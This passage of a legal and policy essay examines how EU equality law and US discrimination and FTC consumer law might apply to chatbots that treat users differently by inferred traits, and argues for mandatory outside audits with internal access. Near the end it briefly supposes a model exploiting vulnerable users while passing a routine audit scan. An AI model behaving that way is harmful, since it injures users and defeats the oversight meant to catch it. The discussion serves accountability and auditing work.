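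In the EU, this may matter less. Separate directives ban race discrimination and sex discrimination in the supply of goods and services. A chatbot is a service, so someone who gets worse advice because of their ethnicity has arguably received a worse service, though no court seems to have ruled on this. The EU's general equality rules on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation cover only work, so users would mostly have to rely on national law for those.

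Neither direct nor indirect discrimination requires intent. A user must first present facts that suggest discrimination, and a matched-prompt test might be enough. The company must then prove that it didn't discriminate. It can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, but direct discrimination by race or sex is much harder to justify. Editing the model's representation of ethnicity could help a court tell whether the discrimination is direct or indirect.

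Users have no general right to demand such an experiment. But in *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's highest court held that once a worker had shown that women earned less on average, an employer with an opaque pay system had to prove that the system was fair. In *Meister* (2012), it held that an employer's refusal to disclose any information could count as evidence of discrimination. A court might extend this reasoning to a company that refuses to have its model examined.

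American law is more fragmented. Federal employment law covers employers and employment agencies, and a personal assistant is probably neither. In 2024, a federal court let a job applicant sue Workday, which makes software for screening candidates, on the theory that the company acted as an agent of the employers who used it. That theory fits less well with an assistant that helps the applicant prepare, because the assistant is working for the applicant.

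Housing is an exception, because advice alone can be illegal. Estate agents are not allowed to steer buyers towards neighbourhoods based on race. A chatbot that steered users based on their inferred ethnicity might break the same law, though this too seems untested.

California's Unruh Act covers businesses of every kind, but generally requires intentional discrimination. An activation reading could show that the model used a person's race, but not that anyone at the company intended it to. Federal agencies are also unlikely to bring cases about unintended effects, because the president ordered them in April 2025 to give such cases low priority.

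### US consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices without proving that the company intended harm. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If the practice targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A company that advertised its companion chatbot as a way to strengthen friendships could face FTC action if the chatbot undermined them.

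A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Users can hardly avoid tailoring they can't see. Substantial injury is harder to establish, because emotional harm ordinarily isn't enough under the FTC's 1980 policy. Money spent on subscriptions or damage to someone's health would make a stronger case.

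The FTC has applied the unfairness rule to an AI system's errors. In 2023, it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of failing to prevent harm from facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for security for five years. The FTC has also ordered companies to provide information about their chatbots, and the states' lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI are still undecided.

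Investigators can demand a company's existing documents, including internal audit results. It is less clear whether they could make the company build a new probe. In federal court, expert evidence must rest on reliable methods, and judges can consider a method's error rate. A reading of one user's profile by a tool like Transluce's decoder would therefore be weak evidence, and a controlled experiment over thousands of conversations would be much stronger.

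### The case for mandatory internal audits

The Commission can demand internal access in particular cases, but that depends on someone suspecting a problem, which users can rarely do. Regular mandatory audits wouldn't depend on complaints. Outside auditors would also be harder to ignore than a company's own staff, and could test whether an inferred attribute caused a difference.

Access also creates risks. The code of practice warns that deeper access can threaten a model's security, and a leak of its weights could not be undone. Audits of real conversations would expose private messages to more people. Regulators may also lack staff. In their 2025 statement, the code's chairs said they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to grow to 200.

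The strongest reason not to require internal readings everywhere is that they are poor at finding problems nobody suspects, as the *AuditBench* results suggest. A company could pass a routine scan for loneliness while its model exploited a group other than lonely users.

It would make more sense to require regular outside tests with varied, realistic users, including vulnerable ones, and to give auditors internal access when those tests reveal an unexplained difference. Companies should have to keep the tested version of the model and its settings so that auditors can repeat the conversations and examine the activations. Otherwise an update could remove the evidence before anyone finds the cause.
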